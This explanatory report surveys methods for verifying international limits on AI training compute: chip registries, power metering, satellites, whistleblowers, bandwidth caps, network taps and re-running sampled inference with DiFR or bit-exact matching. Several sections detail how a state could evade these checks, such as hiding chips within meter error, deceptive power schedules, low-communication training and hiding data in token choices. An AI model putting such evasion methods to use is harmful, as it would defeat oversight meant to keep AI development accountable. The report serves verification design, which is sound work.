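# How Ready Is AI Verification for International Agreements? Methods, Research Priorities and Lead Times

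## What would an AI agreement ask states to prove, and what counts as ready?

AI verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence keep to it. The field is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verification for the most advanced AI. The field borrows the names of its two roles from computer security. The prover is the party that tries to show that it is complying, and the verifier is the party that checks.

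Suppose two rival states agree on a single rule, that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Both take place mainly on AI chips, processors such as data-centre GPUs that are designed for this kind of arithmetic. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Since the rule binds both states, each is both a prover, which has to show its own compliance, and a verifier, which checks the other's.

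The compute a run uses is the number of chips, times the operations each chip sustains per second, times the duration in seconds. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 chips reach the limit in 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little under eight months, and 40,000 chips reach it in under two months. A verifier therefore cannot determine compliance from the size of a building, and has to find out how long the chips ran and what they were used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, notes that an agreement can also set its threshold as a processing speed. A speed is easier to compare with a chip count, but a developer who stays under a speed threshold could still exceed any compute total by training for longer.

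An agreement would also need to define "run" carefully. A state could train a model to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, save the weights, and start a second run of the same size from those weights in another city. The total training of the finished model would then exceed the limit even though each run stayed within it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore expect verifiers to need a way to tell whether training at different sites and times belongs to one model or several.

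No agreement of this kind is in force. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but it does not limit compute. One common objection to such a limit is that nobody could check it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said of China, "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

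States demand more verification when they have more to lose from cheating. Harack and colleagues recall that states held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had solved verification. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A limit on AI training between rivals who both expect AI to decide military power looks much more like the chemical case.

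### What each side wants to know, and what it wants to hide

Each state in the example needs to confirm that the other's reported runs stayed under the limit, that chips reported as serving customers were not training a model, and that no secret site exists. But the records that would confirm this are among the most valuable things a state or its companies own. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, the training code and data would help a competitor build the next one, and usage records contain customers' private information. Some of the chips may also do work for an army or an intelligence service, in which case their job logs would reveal that work to a rival.

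Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. Researchers do not quite agree on where the tradeoff is most acute. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of what chips did far more sensitive than declarations of who owns them and where they are, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, instead finds the tradeoff most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Both can be right, since the address of a commercial data centre is hardly a secret, while the address of a military one may be what its owner most wants to protect.

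The verifier also has information to protect. If the agreement required safety tests, the verifier would need to keep the questions secret, because a prover that knew them in advance could prepare a model to pass.

The main technical answer is to have a machine check the secret material and release only the result. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, hardware in the prover's data centre produces cryptographic commitments while a job runs. Each commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Later the prover brings the actual weights, data and code to a mutually trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have vetted and secured. The cluster confirms that the material matches the earlier commitments, runs the verifier's tests on it, and releases only a result. Baker and colleagues argue for keeping that result very small, because a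 bare "pass" or "fail" can leak very little secret information.

A bare "fail" also gives very little detail to argue about. A state that fails but believes itself innocent will want to know why, and the verifier will want to look closer. That brings back human judgement and the risk of leaks. In 2025, both papers still listed the cluster as work to be done.

### Why the checking starts with chips

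AI development depends on compute, algorithms and data, and a verifier could in principle try to account for any of them. Baker and colleagues choose compute because the alternatives are harder to monitor without intruding on unrelated activities. Stored data and algorithms take up little physical space. Electricity is easy to meter, but most of it is used for purposes other than AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy, that their performance is measurable, and that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

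This choice means verification can detect AI work only above a certain scale. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" compute, meaning the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Their scope largely excludes small models, as well as powerful models that a few people run on a modest number of chips. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover these processors too or limit what they can do.

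A fixed limit also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same 10²⁶ operations and factories keep producing more and faster chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that holding back a specific capability indefinitely is probably not viable, and that verification would serve to oversee the frontier while states prepare defences. Scher (2026) instead argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt to the development of superintelligence would also have to cover research on algorithms and the supply of data. He lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready to implement. Chips are the right place to start when verifying a simple limit on training compute, but checking them would not be enough to verify a halt.

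### Four claims and six layers

Work that the prover has reported to the verifier is declared; everything else is undeclared. From this distinction Baker and colleagues derive four subgoals, each of them a claim for the verifier to establish:

1. The declared work was done as claimed. If a state reports a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the run must really have used the reported code, data and number of operations. The same goes for inference and for work unrelated to AI, because a false report of either could cover for training.
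2. The declared work has the required properties. For a compute limit this means little more than adding up the operations and tracing which runs fed into which model. Another agreement might call for tests of dangerous capabilities, or for a search of the training data for prohibited biological sequences.
3. Known data centres have no unreported work.
4. No hidden data centres or chip collections exist. This includes chips scattered over many small sites, and undeclared clusters inside a data centre that the verifier already knows about.

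If all four claims hold, no large-scale breach is possible. In practice, a state that wants to cheat needs only one gap and will choose the widest. If three of the checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the fourth only twice in ten, the whole regime catches about two violations in ten. It could catch even fewer if a state splits the work between a known data centre and a secret one so that neither part is large enough to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

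Narrower promises take less to verify. A state that only wants to show that a particular model went through a particular test does not have to account for its other chips. A promise that no run anywhere exceeded 10²⁶ operations is a claim about what did not happen, so the verifier needs all four.

The paper then sorts more than twenty mechanisms into six "layers". Each layer, if complete, would cover all four subgoals by itself, so stacking layers adds redundancy.

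- Security features inside AI chips would make the chips keep trustworthy records of their own activity.
- Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that the verifier could compare it with the declared work.
- Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use, to test whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a confidential way to report violations, and a reason to use it.
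- Interviews with personnel might bring out inconsistencies in a false account.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations with their own human, cyber and signals sources.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. Network taps and analog sensors both rely on a mutually trusted cluster to analyse the data they collect, so one compromised cluster could defeat both layers. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people whom the prover can reward, watch or threaten. Treating the layers as six independent chances to catch cheating would therefore overstate the likelihood of detection.

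### Three tests of readiness

Researchers already grade these methods, but the grades are coarse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the same label, "requires R&D", to training records that an inspector can replay and to a guarantee processor that wipes its secrets when someone breaks into it. A government that wanted to rely on either would need to know what kind of work remained. A more useful grading would assess separately whether each method works in a laboratory, works across a large data centre, and withstands a state that controls the building and its staff.

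The laboratory test asks for the right answer on a few machines, with an operator who cooperates.

In a large data centre, the same method has to work with thousands of chips, constant repairs and many customers at once, without slowing the work down too much or raising too many false alarms. A check that wrongly flags one job in 10,000 would seem very accurate in a laboratory, but in a data centre that handles 100,000 jobs a day it would wrongly flag ten every day. Some designs try to reduce how much has to be monitored. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, so that the verifier doesn't have to attach equipment to every chip or server.

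The hostile-state test is the hardest because the prover owns the wiring and the power supply, employs everyone on site, and can assign a national laboratory to defeat a device. Harack and colleagues assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that breaks the rules when it expects not to get caught.

Measurements of power use show how much these tests can differ. Power meters are a mature technology, and a working chip draws more current than an idle one. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a power record can rule out when the prover is trying to deceive. They define β as the largest hidden computation that the record cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. A value above 1 means the record cannot rule out any amount of hidden work up to full capacity, and on Nvidia A100 chips the worst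 case was 1.16. One schedule that matched the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity. Under the tightest restrictions on the prover, which included a verifier who can re-run the declared work under observed conditions, β fell to 0.059. If those fractions carried over to the example cluster of 10,000 chips, the deceptive schedule would hide the work of at least 4,100 chips, and the most restricted prover could still hide the work of up to 590.

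Confidential computing, a set of chip features that isolate a running program from the machine's owner and attest to what is running, is closer to use. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, but they expect current versions to be hackable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that its confidentiality would hold against every state. Much of the expert disagreement concerns this third test. The Board found no consensus that hardware mechanisms can work between states, and opinions ranged as far as "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues, however, think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable.

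Methods need not pass the tests in order. A whistleblower programme needs almost no laboratory testing, and it is more likely to expose a larger project, which has more people who might talk. Baker and colleagues rate such programmes as ready to implement but their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A state can influence both factors by choosing its own staff.

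## What could inspectors check with technology that exists today?

The checks that need no new technology are mostly old arms-control methods applied to data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how soon states could use dozens of verification mechanisms, giving under a year for chip registries, chip counts, staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and satellite images. They have low confidence in most of the estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* says in-person inspections could still begin almost immediately.

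Suppose that a state signs the limit of 10²⁶ operations and declares one site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Counting chips and keeping them in place

The state first enters every AI chip in a registry, with its identifier, owner and location. Anyone who later sells a chip has to update the entry. Scher and Thiergart suggest that registration could begin at sites drawing more than 1 megawatt (MW), roughly the consumption of 1,000 H100s. This threshold might cover thousands or tens of thousands of data centres. Inspectors can compare the registry with factory records to find new chips that left a plant but were never registered, though this won't reveal older chips that their owners never reported.

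Nobody knows how many of those there would be. *How to Catch a GPU* cites counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it identified the buildings that held only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so governments with legal powers should be able to locate many more chips.

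Inspectors then visit the site and compare a random sample of chips with the registry. If the state had moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips elsewhere, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The sample would not reveal unregistered chips in a locked room, so inspectors also need the right to walk through the whole building. The chips must also have identifiers that a state cannot copy. Scher and Thiergart think a hostile state could fake ordinary serial numbers, and they are unsure whether the secret keys inside current chips would be much more secure.

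Seals and cameras can help inspectors check what happened between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already puts uniquely numbered seals on containers of nuclear material, and its inspectors look for signs of tampering when they return. In a data centre, inspectors would probably install their own cameras pointed at the chips. The footage would show if somebody removed a chip, added one or changed the cabling, but not what the chips were computing.

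Monitors from the other party to the agreement would check what enters and leaves the site through its gates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the precedent of START I, the US–Soviet nuclear treaty, which provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. This should stop a state from passing an inspection and then trucking the chips away. The monitors would still miss data sent out by cable and chips that were never brought to a declared site.

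### What a one per cent error can hide

Inspectors can also use a power meter to check the number of chips. An H100 draws about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 MW. If a state reports 100,000 H100s at a site and the meter shows much more than 130 MW, the site probably holds equipment that the state did not report.

But a meter with an error of 1 per cent leaves 1.3 MW unexplained, which is enough to power 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A state could hide 10,000 chips across ten sites of this size, and they would reach the limit in under eight months if the state could use them together in one training run.

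In practice the uncertainty could be much larger than the meter's error. Scher and Thiergart note that a mixture of old and new chips, or of AI and other computing, makes the expected consumption hard to calculate. A state could also run its declared chips slightly below the expected power and use the difference to run hidden ones. At the improvement rate Scher and Thiergart cite, about 1.6-fold per year, hidden chips two years newer than the H100 would do about 2.5 times as much work as H100s with the same 1.3 MW.

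Power accounting can expose a large undeclared hall inside a declared site, but probably not a few racks. It also provides little information about how the state uses its declared chips, as Kimpson and colleagues show in their work on deceptive schedules.

### Looking for sites nobody declared

Inspectors can count, seal and meter equipment only at the sites they know about. To find other sites, a verifier depends on people willing to talk and on signs visible from outside.

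Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum and a reporting channel that works even under intense state surveillance. A state might still stop its engineers from reaching such a channel, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, where staff meet an inspector in person without having to ask. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety.

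Financial rewards can also encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that follow from their information, and three people who reported misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. This precedent is encouraging, but it is weak for secret state projects because the Merrill Lynch informants had their government's protection, while an engineer who exposed a secret government project would be acting against their own government.

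According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A single site of about 10 MW would be enough to break the limit in the running example. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. Infrared images can add evidence of steady heat, but satellite images of either kind are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other.

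A careful state would probably split up any chips it wanted to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the consumption of 5,500 American homes. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide even larger sites, such as building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data centre inside a power plant. Customs and financial records might still reveal the purchases, though a state could buy through shell companies or use older or domestically made chips.

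Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should track chips from the factory rather than count on finding secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Tracking works well for chips made after an agreement starts, but the verifier has to rely on declarations, sales records and intelligence for the millions already sold.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

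Even a perfect count of the declared chips would not show whether they were training a model or running one for customers. Slowing the connections between groups of chips is one way to restrict what they can do without anyone reading the code they run.

A large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates an update to the model's weights. The groups then combine their updates before the next step. Each update contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Inference doesn't require this exchange, because a group that holds a copy of the model only takes in and sends out text, which is tiny by comparison.

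Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, running on "pods" of 128 H100 chips. Each update is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a training step takes 6.2 seconds. For inference, they assumed that a pod reads 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at 17 bits each.

| Traffic for one pod of 128 chips | Rate in each direction |
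|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with updates 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Inference on text (incoming) | 85 kilobytes per second |

The proposed limit equals 1 megabit per second, or 125,000 bytes per second. For a larger model with a trillion weights, each update would be 2 terabytes and would take 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days, to send at that rate. A training run needs a great many updates. Even at 1 megabyte per second, eight times the limit, each update would take about 23 days.

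Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment that has a slow and a fast setting, and use cameras to confirm which one is on. The site would need the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, because loading Llama over the slow link would take about 75 days. A cheating site could also use the fast setting to exchange training updates. But at Llama's pace, it would run about 28,000 training steps in the 48 hours between exchanges, far more than the few hundred in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite.

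Those experiments, from 2023 and 2024, show how a developer could get around the limit. One team trained a small model of 150 million weights on separate groups of chips that exchanged updates only every 500 steps, and got results similar to ordinary training. With 1.1 billion weights, exchanging updates every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and exchanging them every 500 steps gave worse results still. Another team compressed updates 117-fold without harming the result, but only when fine-tuning an existing model. Scher and Thiergart assumed that each technique would cut the data exchanged a hundredfold, or 10,000-fold together.

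With no savings, sending one Llama update over the slow link takes about a million times as long as computing a step. A 10,000-fold saving would reduce the slowdown to about 100-fold, the level Scher and Thiergart were aiming for. If the best results, 500 steps between updates and 117-fold compression, could be combined on a large model, the slowdown would be about 18-fold. An eight-month run would then still take more than eleven years, but a further tenfold saving would cut that to a little over one year. An agreement should therefore not fix the limit permanently, and figures from 2023 and 2024 are already too old to base it on.

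A change in how developers train models could matter more than better compression. Scher and Thiergart warn that most training computation might one day go into generating data for a model to learn from. That work is inference, which the slow links would barely affect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, already works partly this way.

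The limit has practical problems too. A hidden radio link at the speed of a 5G phone would be 500 times faster than the permitted cable, so inspectors might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals. The cable might be too slow for permitted services that produce images or video. A state that decided to leave the agreement could easily restore the fast connections.

The United States has considered a related restriction for exports. According to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce, a market research firm, a draft rule would require some buyers of American AI chips to run software that prevents the chips from being linked into large clusters. Software is cheaper than special cabling and resident inspectors, but it is a much weaker safeguard against a state that controls the machines running it.

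### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. If chips cannot securely report their location, inspectors can count them in person. If no secure hardware exists for testing a rival's model, inspectors can sit beside the developers while they run the tests. Inspectors can also, without new equipment, read the code on a set of chips and judge whether the chips are training a large model.

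Inspectors could count chips today using a list of identifiers, which would reveal how many chips a site holds and where they are, but little else. Reading code, by contrast, would expose the secrets that the state wants to protect. Network taps and recomputation could expose much less than reading code, but they depend on a mutually trusted computing cluster, which nobody has built yet.

Scher and Thiergart propose a compromise in which inspectors would read the code for a short period while instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic. These measurements would serve as a signature of the approved job. Afterwards, the inspectors would watch only the instruments and ask to see code again if the readings deviated from the signature.

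This would be harder to fool than judging a rival's chips from power readings alone. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training that uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity while inference uses 20 per cent. A state could disguise the training by running it at half speed, and might accept that it would take twice as long. If inspectors were checking for a signature, the state would have to make the training imitate one particular job. However, nobody was trying to deceive the classifier in the experiments behind this idea. Inspectors would also need to know that the code they read is the code that ran, and they would have to return whenever the site introduced a substantially new kind of job.

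Keeping inspectors from leaking what they learn would itself be a burden. One suggestion is that they live on site, with restricted communication home, until the secrets they have seen go out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. An agreement covering many sites would need many specialists, and few would accept such terms.

Even ordinary visits would require many inspections. New START, the later nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 a year. In 2023 researchers estimated that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW. Visiting each of them once a year would take almost 28 times as many inspections as New START, and many of the visits would find no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart propose moving AI chips into fewer buildings, away from military installations and other computing. This would reduce both the number of visits and how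 much unrelated secret work inspectors might see. But moving the chips takes time and money, so replacing technology with access would still require preparation before the first inspection.

### Switching off what nobody can check

MIRI's draft treaty, which appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let inspectors go further. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls it an illustrative example and notes that its drafters are not policymakers.

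Under *Article VII*, states would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. An international agency would choose the methods, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running declared work. It could also limit the chips' speed, the bandwidth between them or the numerical precision of their calculations. If the agency judged that the available methods could not provide enough assurance, the hardware "must be powered off", even without evidence of a violation. Inspectors or other approved means would keep confirming that it stayed off.

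Of the available options, this one best protects secrecy. The verifier doesn't need to see any code, weights or customer data, and a power reading close to zero is much easier to interpret than one of 130 MW. Inspectors would still have to look for backup generators, but that is a familiar kind of search. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on this last resort when it treats known sites as a solvable problem, but it analyses only technical feasibility and leaves out commercial and sovereignty objections.

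Those objections would be serious, because an order to shut down the example site would idle about $3 billion of chips, along with every service that depended on them. That figure assumes 16 H100s cost about $500,000, the estimate Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller version of MIRI's proposal. If the building also housed ordinary computing, cutting its power would stop that too. States would be reluctant to let an agency order shutdowns without a way to appeal, especially if they thought a rival could influence its judgement. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. A government that thinks the danger is smaller would have much less reason to accept its terms.

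*Article VII* would also let the agency verify sites differently according to how sensitive they are for national security. Armies would probably insist on something like this, but a state trying to cheat would most want to put its chips at a lightly checked military site.

Shutdown does not address undeclared chips, for which MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, sets a very low threshold. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the running example, and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but a single pod of 128 would need six months, without exchanging any data with other pods. Slow links between pods of that size would therefore not enforce the 10²⁴ limit.

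Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. Article VI of the draft would permit sales of AI chips only to states that had joined the treaty, which would help keep new chips within the verification system. Inspectors would need sales records, intelligence or informants to find existing chips. A state that had kept enough chips out of the registry could obey an order to switch off its declared site and continue training elsewhere.

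## How well does recording and re-running AI workloads work?

Powering down a site shows that its chips are idle, but most states would want to keep their chips running. The verifier then needs evidence about individual jobs. Recomputation is the main proposal for getting that evidence without having inspectors read code. A computer re-runs a random sample of the recorded work, and the verifier learns only whether the results match the record.

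### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose that the state with 100,000 H100s declares that its chips only answer customers' questions. Checking this claim takes five steps.

1. A network tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of chips. For inference, the important part is the prompts going in and the replies coming out.
2. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string that commits the state to exactly that data. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the state stores the data itself.
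3. The verifier picks some of the recorded segments at random.
4. The state loads the data for those segments, with the model's weights and code, into the mutually trusted cluster. The cluster checks the data against the hashes and runs the jobs again.
5. The cluster reports a pass or a fail, and nothing else leaves the site.

The state has to commit to its records before the verifier picks which segments to check. If the state knew the sample in advance, it could behave honestly in those segments and cheat in the others.

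Tapping network traffic needs little new technology. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that stock exchanges, armed forces and telephone companies already use taps. The exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading data. Those taps serve the network's owner, but a treaty tap would have to work in a building owned by the party it monitors. It would also supply only raw evidence. The tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not address undeclared chips or whether the recorded work obeys the rules.

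The cluster is much harder to build, because the state fears it will leak the weights and the verifier fears the state has rigged it to pass everything. Nuclear arms control offers a small precedent in CIVET, a warhead inspection system that analysed detector readings on simple, fully inspectable hardware and gave inspectors only a go or no-go result. Re-running a large AI model requires far more complicated hardware.

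A verifier who could choose any test could extract a secret through one-bit verdicts by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on. With 10,000 checks, it would learn 1,250 bytes a day. That is far less than the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B, but it might be enough to describe the idea behind a new training method. Both sides would therefore have to approve every test program before the cluster runs it.

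### What a one per cent sample catches

Let *f* be the share of segments that the cluster re-runs and *k* the number of illicit segments in the record. Each illicit segment escapes selection with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of picking at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If the cluster checks 1 per cent of segments and 500 are illicit, the chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent.

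The chance of sampling part of an illicit run depends heavily on segment length. At the speed assumed earlier, all 100,000 chips together would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. If each segment covers one hour of the whole site's work, the illicit run fills 556 segments, and a 1 per cent sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If each segment covers a full day, the run fills only 23, and the chance falls to 21 per cent.

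A verifier can also fix the number of checks rather than the share of work it checks. Cankaya calculates that if 10,000 checks all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.03 per cent of the work was illicit. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the site, which makes sampling attractive for very large data centres. If all segments involve equal amounts of computation, 0.03 per cent of the example site's work is the output of 30 chips, which would need more than 200 years to reach the limit.

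This arithmetic assumes that the records are complete. A job that never crossed a tapped cable cannot turn up in any sample, however large.

The 99.3 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 500 illicit segments also depends on re-runs reliably distinguishing honest work from dishonest work. If re-runs detect only one in ten of the illicit segments checked, that chance drops to 39 per cent. With thousands of checks a day, even a low false-alarm rate would produce a steady stream of accusations against an honest state.

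### Why honest results differ

AI chips make it difficult to compare two results because they round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

An AI model performs billions of such additions for every piece of text. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A change in order slightly shifts the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply can then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the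 AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the top-scoring token.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far a recorded reply departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have written. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random. The software draws a random number for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature setting, adds the result to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers. In the Token-DiFR version, the provider and the verifier share the seed, so an honest provider's results differ from the verifier's mainly because of rounding.

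The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This is often three to five times as efficient as generating the reply token by token. At each position the verifier notes which token it would have picked. If that is the recorded token, the divergence is zero. Otherwise it is the gap between the two totals:

δ = (*s*ᵥ + *T* · *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₚ + *T* · *g*ₚ)

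Here *s* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number, *T* is the temperature, and the subscripts stand for the verifier's token and the provider's. Rounding occasionally produces a small gap when two tokens are nearly tied. A different model produces more and larger gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

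In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then imitated a provider that saves money by storing the weights with only 4 bits of precision. Within 300 tokens, the method separated this model from the honest one with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a batch from the altered model scored higher than an honest batch more than 999 times in 1,000. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected a wrong seed, a less precise working memory and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, all within a few thousand tokens. The temperature change was harder to detect with Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, because the verifier had to accept more variation as honest.

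A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values with each reply, using 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprinting methods. Two of those methods, both from 2025, are TOPLOC, which records the largest internal values, and LOGIC, which records the scores of the most likely tokens. But these fingerprints prove only that the model could have processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could write anything it liked, run it through the model and submit a perfect fingerprint. A state could therefore send out the results of secret work disguised as replies to customers.

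Token-DiFR leaves much less room for hidden data, though still some. If a state could choose freely between two tokens at the 2 per cent of positions where honest runs disagree, each billion tokens could carry about 20 million hidden bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Smuggling out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 300 trillion tokens, but a short report would fit easily. The tests also used mistakes and shortcuts that a commercial provider might make, whereas a state would study the threshold and try to stay just below it.

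### Matching every bit

An agreement might not have to tolerate any variation between the original results and the re-run. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified, widely used inference software on rented Nvidia chips. Whenever he kept the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of the model between chips and the batch size the same, the results were identical to the last bit. Results from separate A100 cards at two cloud companies also matched.

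He found only one source of real randomness, which was that some routines let different parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This affected some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, using a different routine removed the problem.

Of the conditions on Cankaya's list, only the batch size keeps changing while a service is running, so the state would have to log one extra whole number for each pass through the model. The verifier would not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and he reports that it predicts their results exactly for Qwen 3 4B. Rounding errors can then be evidence of unreported requests, because a state that added such requests to a batch would change the batch size, and usually the errors too.

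However, some batch sizes gave identical results. When the chips were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference, so the rounding would not expose extra requests. The evidence also comes from a small model, with about a hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, and Cankaya has not yet optimised his program for speed.

Developers could instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20 per cent of its throughput with an early version, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 models.

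Karvonen and colleagues expect tolerant methods to remain necessary because providers use many kinds of chips and their own custom software. But they are considering verification by customers, who cannot make a provider log its batch sizes. A treaty could require such a log, so exact matching seems the better goal for an agreement, with DiFR as a fallback for jobs that nobody can reproduce exactly.

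### A design without shared chips

Re-running work exactly still requires machines that both sides trust. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, advises researchers to give up on building complex chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, without visibly changing its layout. Under the design in his *System Overview*, a 2026 working draft, each side therefore relies on its own processors. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as enclosures and splitters made of fused glass fibre.

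The tap belongs to the verifier but handles the state's raw data, so the state will want proof that it sends out only hashes. A glass splitter gives the state a copy of everything the tap emits. The state calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice any extra message. The tap could also hide a signal in the timing or colour of its light, so the state's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on as fresh pulses at times it chooses. Another splitter returns a copy of these pulses to the verifier's device, which checks that the state hasn't altered the hashes.

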